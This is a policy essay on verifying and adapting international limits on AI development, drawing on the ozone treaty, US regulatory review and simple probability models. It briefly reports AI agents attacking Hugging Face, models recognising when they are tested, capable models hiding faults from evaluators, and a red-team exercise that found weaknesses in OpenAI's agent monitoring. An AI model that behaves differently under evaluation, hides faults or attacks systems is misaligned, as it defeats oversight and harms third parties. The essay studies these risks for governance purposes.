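States have more to hide from each other than a lab has from an evaluator it has chosen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal check as one that proves compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), published by the initiative, is the broadest study of the problem. It examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed. A Lawfare article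 that builds on the study concludes that checking AI agreements is possible but not trivial.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining six largely independent checks. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a breach, all six together would have an 88 percent chance. The real figure would probably be lower, because a secret data centre might escape several checks at once. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have never faced a determined attack.

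Countries could begin checking before the technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for checks that are not yet feasible. For instance, inspectors could count the chips and examine how they are connected. But the Soviet Union refused this kind of access in 1963, and today's governments would worry that inspectors might steal a model's weights or learn about military work.

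Most of these checks exist only in part:

| Check | What exists | What nobody has yet shown to work |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Satellite images, sales records, optional location software | A complete register that rival countries trust |
| Records of chip use | Figures that Anthropic published about itself | A disclosure that outsiders have audited |
| Evidence from hardware | Signed statements of a chip's software | Proof of what a hostile owner's chips have been doing |
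| Proof of which model ran | A working prototype | Routine use across a whole lab |
| Embedded evaluators | METR's team at Anthropic | Equal access at every frontier lab, including in China |
| Whistleblower protection | Some national and state laws | Protection in every country that joins |

The most valuable next step would be trials in which people try to cheat. METR and Redwood Research did something similar in a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, where they found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. To test compute disclosures, one team at a lab could hide a harmless project while auditors looked for it. The results would be much better evidence than the estimate of 6 percent.

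### Why research is harder to check than training

Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks, but research on better training methods can be done through many small experiments. The result may be an idea that fits in a few lines of code. An engineer can take that idea to another company, and inspectors would find no unusual machine or building. Researchers working on a forbidden method may also use the same tools, and even the same AI agents, as colleagues fixing a fault in a product.

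Most work on verification addresses activities that are easier to check than recursive self-improvement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers AI development and deployment that use thousands of high-end chips. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers that defines AI verification as checking how developers train systems, what the systems can do and whether safety testing was done properly. But a lab can automate its research for months before there is a new system to examine.

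Countries could check only large training runs, but Lifland warns that this would leave labs free to keep finding better methods. The labs could then make a sudden jump once they had permission to train again. Spies could also steal the unused discoveries. To prevent this, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban some kinds of research as well as large training runs. Checking that ban would depend much more on people, through measures such as interviews with researchers, and would intrude further into ordinary scientific work.

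The rule against showing a model's reasoning to its grader is much easier to check, because breaking it leaves evidence in the code and training records, which an embedded evaluator can examine.

For automated research, a cap is more tolerant of imperfect checks than a complete stop. Take two equal labs that would normally spend 64 percent of their chips on capabilities research, and suppose again that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. One lab obeys the agreement and the other secretly uses some extra chips. After a year, the cheat would be ahead by this much of its normal progress:

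| Share of its chips the cheat hides | If both agreed to stop | If both agreed to a 15 percent cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.5 months | 6 days |
| 6 percent | 3.7 months | 1.1 months |

The cap has a serious drawback, because both labs would keep improving their models at about half their normal speed. But if auditors can't find the last few percent of a lab's chips, its rivals have much less to fear from cheating under a cap than under a promise to stop. The first few chips add the most speed, and under a promise to stop, the rivals would be using none. The difference may be smaller in practice, because some experiments are useless below a certain size.

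## How a limit could tighten or loosen with new evidence

Even a limit that auditors can enforce will go out of date as labs find better methods and researchers learn more about the dangers. Some regulators prepare for this by deciding in advance how they will gather new evidence and use it to revise a rule, which researchers call planned adaptation. The best-known international example is the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

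### How the ozone treaty changes

In 1987 countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica, and the negotiators left room to change the numbers. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) does this in four steps:

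1. At least every four years, panels of experts report on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed change to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others.
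4. The decision binds every party, normally from six months after the official notice goes out.

A vote rarely binds countries that opposed it, and this procedure does so only for chemicals already in the treaty. To add a new one, the parties have to adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. They used both routes in London in 1990. According to the UN's environment programme, UNEP, the adjustments took effect in 1991 and the amendment in 1992.

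The parties tightened the CFC limits for developed countries twice in five years, as *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* and BuildingGreen's *Faster CFC Phase-out* describe:

| Meeting | Permitted use of CFCs, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50 percent by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | None by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25 percent from 1994, none from 1996 |

Developing countries had ten more years to comply. The parties also made much smaller changes. In 1995, citing the expert assessments, they replaced the figure 3.1 with 2.8 in the formula that limits HCFCs, a group of substitutes for CFCs (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*).

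The original treaty also made the stricter limit the default if the parties could not agree. According to a copy of the 1987 text, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), the 50 percent cut would go ahead unless a two-thirds majority, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

The treaty appears to be working. The 2025 ozone hole was one of the five weakest since 1992, and its maximum ozone loss was about 27 percent below the 1990–2010 average, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). Measurements have also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Later research traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. But the monitoring network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*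 (2026), so future assessments may have less evidence.

Tightening the limits on CFCs was easier because companies found substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. AI labs that gave up automated research would have no equally fast substitute, so they would probably resist new evidence more than chemical companies did.

### Why few rules revise themselves

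Governments often promise to revisit old rules, but few do it systematically. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 US federal initiatives, mostly on health, safety and the environment. To qualify as planned adaptation, a programme had to commit in advance to re-evaluating a policy from scratch and make a systematic effort to collect new evidence for that review. Only five qualified, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

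In six of the other initiatives, agencies promised to review rules every two, three or five years, but McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept its promise. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence. The highway safety agency published studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of nobody using them to change a rule. McCray and colleagues found their cases through a lawyers' report and informal enquiries, so five in 32 is only a rough guide to how rare planned adaptation is.

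The air pollution programme is the most developed of the five. Since 1980 the law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards for six pollutants every five years. Policy officials consider a new standard only after agency scientists have summarised the research and an outside committee has checked the summary. The agency has missed deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued, but it has tightened some standards and relaxed others.

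The agency has also changed what it measures. Its standard for airborne particles at first covered all of them. Studies then showed that small particles do the most harm, so the agency limited those under 10 micrometres and later those under 2.5. An AI agreement would also need to let its measure change, because the first one, whether training compute or pretraining loss, will probably prove poor.

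McCray and colleagues noticed that outsiders, usually Congress, had imposed these programmes on the agencies. The programmes also separated the people who assess the evidence from the people who change the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates plane crashes but does not license aircraft. Staff of the agency that licenses aircraft can help with an investigation but have no part in deciding the probable cause. Authorities have adopted more than 80 percent of the board's recommendations.

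A scheduled review also gives people a reason to do research. Few people will pay to study a question that officials consider settled. When the particle standard was due for review, Congress gave the agency more research money than it had requested. Reviews also need steady funding. Experts used to update nutrition standards about every five years, but after their core funding ended, they could update them only when they found sponsors.

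The survey did not measure results, so it doesn't prove that the revised rules were better. Agencies also have sensible reasons to avoid revision. It is hard to make companies obey a rule that may soon be loosened, and McCray and colleagues suspect that firms would rather have a bad rule than one that keeps changing. That argument is weaker for AI, where a numerical limit can become much looser in practice even if the number stays the same.

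### A compute limit that has to fall

The faster training becomes more efficient, the faster a compute limit has to fall to keep blocking the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

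The rate itself is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates for different families of models ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. An earlier study of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. Each rate implies a very different limit:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit after one year | Limit after two years |
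|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

Developers could not safely fix one of these schedules permanently in an agreement, but they could agree on how, and how often, to re-estimate the rate. At a sixfold yearly gain, a limit left unrevised for four years, the longest gap the ozone treaty allows between assessments, would end up almost 1,300 times too high. With yearly reviews, it would be six times too high just before each review, and with quarterly reviews, about 1.6 times too high. The FRONTIER Act would not let officials lower its threshold.

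A falling limit is also harder to enforce. A lab that needs 100,000 H100 chips for a run of 10^26 operations would need only about 2,800 to do a run of 2.8 × 10^24 operations in the same time, and that many chips can fit in an ordinary data centre. A limit that low would cover many more companies and perhaps some universities. At some point, switching to another measure would be better than lowering the limit further.

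### How much one test should change

New evidence about danger is rarely conclusive. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a method is catastrophic, and evaluators have a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous methods but wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. Of 1,000 such methods, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would flag 80 dangerous methods and 90 safe ones, so a flag should raise the lab's estimate to 80/170, or about 47 percent. It would pass 20 dangerous methods and 810 safe ones, so a clean result should lower the estimate to 20/830, or about 2.4 percent.

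In the two-lab game, a lab gains by racing alone when the danger is below 4 percent. A clean test result would bring this lab's estimate of the danger below 4 percent, so it would be tempted to race even if its rival stopped. If the test raised a flag, the lab would prefer to stop if it saw at least a 10 percent chance that its rival would stop too, down from the 45 percent it needed before the test.

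The test could also bring together labs that disagree:

| Belief that the method is catastrophic | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.4 percent | 47 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.2 percent | 7.5 percent |

These labs are on opposite sides of the 4 percent line before the test, but either result would put them on the same side. So even if they cannot agree to stop today, they might agree today to stop if the test comes out badly. They would have to settle on the test and its error rates before running it, because each lab would be tempted to dispute them after seeing the result.

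A lab's 4 percent threshold is not a good standard for everyone else, because it comes from the lab's own profits and losses. Few people would accept a 2.4 percent chance of catastrophe. Three clean results from independent tests would lower that estimate to about 0.12 percent, and a fourth would lower it to 0.03 percent. But tests that miss the same problems are not independent, so repeating them adds little evidence.

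Tests can also miss dangerous methods when models recognise that they are being tested, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that models are getting better at this. If this reduced the share of dangerous methods that the test catches from 80 to 40 percent, a clean result would lower the estimated chance that the method is dangerous only to 6.9 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, the test has to catch about two-thirds of dangerous methods for a clean result to bring that chance below 4 percent. Evaluators can estimate the share it catches by planting known faults and counting how many they find.

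### Who would assess the evidence

A lab should not judge evidence that could stop its own work. Two international groups already assess the science of AI. One group, of 100 experts including nominees of 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, produced the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The other is a UN panel that the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in their personal capacities.

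The UN's AI panel works quickly for a body of this kind. It publishes annual reports, while the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The AI panel can also publish short briefs between reports, with less scientific scrutiny. The first brief came out on September 21, 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

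In that brief, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty about the risk as evidence that AI agents will stay controllable. It found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

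Such findings do not automatically lead to action. The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and its next annual report will inform a UN discussion in May 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*). The ozone experts do not make policy either, but they report to governments that can vote to change a binding limit. AI has no binding limit yet, so for now the UN panel's work resembles the highway safety agency's studies, from which people learned without changing the rules.

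The panel would also need better evidence. Its own report calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic". Embedded evaluators such as METR could supply measurements from inside the labs, and the panel could interpret them. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big US technology companies. The rule for crash investigations would suit these four, who could contribute their expertise but not take part in the final judgement.

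### What would tighten a limit

A limit could tighten after a serious incident, a failed safety test or a sudden acceleration in progress. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method could detect an acceleration. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of speed within two or three months. But it also raised false alarms in 38 percent of the simulations where nothing had changed.

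If the chance of a real acceleration were one in five, and the method never missed one, an alarm would be right only about 40 percent of the time. That would justify an inspection or a freeze of a month or two, but not a permanent cut. An exact threshold is also risky. On real data, the method showed a 1.95-fold speedup in progress around April 2024, just short of the doubling that Ho and colleagues were looking for. A response that grows with the evidence would work better than one that starts only once the pace of progress has doubled.

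### Who has to prove what

A limit could loosen only if developers show that a method is safe enough, or it could loosen unless regulators show that the method is still too dangerous. Which side has to prove its case can decide whether the limit stays. In 1989, after ten years of work, the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos. Two years later a court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that less burdensome rules would fail. A drug company, by contrast, has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

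The FRONTIER Act puts most of the burden of proof on the government, because its orders would lapse without new findings. If experts could not agree, the lab would resume work. An agreement on recursive self-improvement could instead keep the limit in place until developers met the release condition. This approach is easier to justify where a mistake might be irreversible, although it would also delay safe methods.

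Developers could present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An AI lab might argue that its model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model has no tendency to cause it.

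A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, and an official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had already assumed the plane was safe. Larsen and colleagues think a promise to write "a viable safety case" would be easier to game than a limit on pretraining loss. Pachocki's condition for crossing such a limit, a milestone in people's ability to understand and monitor AI, has the same weakness until someone defines the milestone.

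Developers could make a release condition more concrete by agreeing on the experiment in advance. For recursive self-improvement, evaluators could plant faults in small research models, have each model help build a successor, and check whether independent testers find the faults passed on to it. If the testers found all of 60 such faults, they could be 95 percent confident of missing fewer than one in 20 of that kind. Naturally occurring faults might be harder to find, so the experiment could be only part of the case.

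### When the experts disagree

Assessors will often look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions, so an agreement has to say how many of them must be satisfied. Suppose each of five assessors makes the same errors as the test described earlier, wrongly clearing 20 percent of dangerous methods and wrongly blocking 10 percent of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the voting rule matters a great deal:

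| Votes needed to lift the limit | Chance of releasing a dangerous method | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 5.8 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Four of five | 0.7 percent | 8 percent |
| All five | 0.03 percent | 41 percent |

Requiring all five assessors to approve a method would let any one of them block it, and two in five safe methods would stay off limits. Requiring four of five looks better for a method whose failure would be irreversible. Real assessors would share much of their data and training, so they could all make the same mistake, and the extra votes would protect only against individual misjudgements.

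The default can also depend on the stakes. In the United States, a company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless regulators object, but it cannot sell the drug until they approve it. An AI agreement could similarly let small, contained experiments go ahead unless assessors objected, but forbid full-scale use until they approved it.

### What builds up under a limit

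The main technical objection to temporary limits is overhang, the unused means of progress that build up while a limit is in force and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Larsen and colleagues expect almost any limit to create some. If labs cannot train models below a certain loss, they can still discover better training methods and save them for later. A cap on research leaves them with chips they could switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves them with newer models they have not yet used.

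Ho and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the size of the jump. Before 2026, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Without more training compute, better algorithms would have added about 0.3 points a year, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. A lab that stopped training larger models for a year but continued its research might therefore make up more than half of a normal year's progress as soon as it could use that research. If it had also acquired more chips, it might make up all of it.

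Larsen and colleagues reply that overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Even if labs caught up immediately, people would have had an extra year to work on safety. But they would then face a year's worth of new capabilities all at once, which is a bad way to test their safeguards.

Lifting the limit gradually would reduce this problem. If labs stopped for a year and the limit then rose at twice the normal pace of progress, they would take another year to return to the old trend, or two years at one and a half times the normal pace. Each step could have its own release condition, so a bad result would stop the next increase. Larsen and colleagues would also like to restrict research on better algorithms, which would keep the overhang from growing as large but is much harder to check.

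### Limits that move only one way

Under commercial pressure, a limit could only ever loosen. Biologists relaxed their rules after Asilomar because years of experiments supported the change, but a company may relax a rule simply because following it is about to become expensive. Shortly before its models began to greatly speed up its research, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

Political fear can also keep a limit in place after the evidence no longer supports it. An official who approves a method that causes a disaster will get the blame, while few people notice the benefits lost to an unnecessary ban. The US rule that kept strep vaccines out of human trials for decades shows how long a restriction can last when nobody has to review it.

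The changes to US air standards are the best evidence that a limit can move in both directions, though they come from a single programme in one country. The ozone treaty is less informative because its parties have mostly tightened their controls, which is mostly what the science called for. Nobody knows whether they would have loosened them as readily if CFCs had turned out to be harmless.

An AI agreement could allow the limit to be tightened quickly in an emergency, but the emergency change would expire after a few months unless a full review confirmed it. Permanent changes in either direction would wait for a scheduled review, at which the assessors would publish the evidence and their votes. These rules would prevent a lab from loosening the limit just before crossing it, or a frightened government from making a temporary stop permanent by doing nothing.

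### Evidence that comes too late

The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they make major decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. A limit therefore has to allow for delays. If assessors take three months to detect a problem and governments take another three to respond, the process has to start at least six months before AI reaches the dangerous level.

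That distance grows as progress speeds up. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI's pretraining loss would fall by about 0.08 in six months. To stop at 0.70, where Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities to begin, developers would have needed to start the process at about 0.78, and OpenAI's loss is already below that. The ozone treaty's procedure would be even slower. A proposed change normally takes at least a year to become binding, and the loss would fall by about 0.16 in a year.

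Developers could set the first limit well below the level they suspect is dangerous and agree in advance on what happens when they reach it, so that nobody has to negotiate during an emergency. A limit that low would stop some harmless work, and critics could fairly say that the evidence did not yet justify it. But a rule that waits for strong evidence also relies on the uncertain assumption that the evidence will arrive before the disaster.

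### Learning about a forbidden method

A complete ban could prevent people from ever finding out whether it was necessary. A lab that put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent would still put it there years later, and a sceptic would still put it at 1 percent. Biologists avoided this problem because they could study weakened bacteria in secure laboratories. Similarly, researchers who edit embryos can learn a good deal without starting a pregnancy.

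Some evidence about automated research already exists. Labs have records of how earlier models helped to build later ones, and evaluators could search these records for faults that passed from one model to the next. Experiments on small, isolated models could add to this evidence, but some faults may appear only in models capable enough to hide them. Finding no faults in small models should therefore count for less than finding none in large ones.

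This is a reason to cap automated research, or to make labs wait before using new models for it, rather than ban it completely. Either limit would let labs use the method at a reduced level while evaluators watched the results. The labs would run some of the risk that the limit is meant to control, but they would also produce the evidence that could justify changing the limit.
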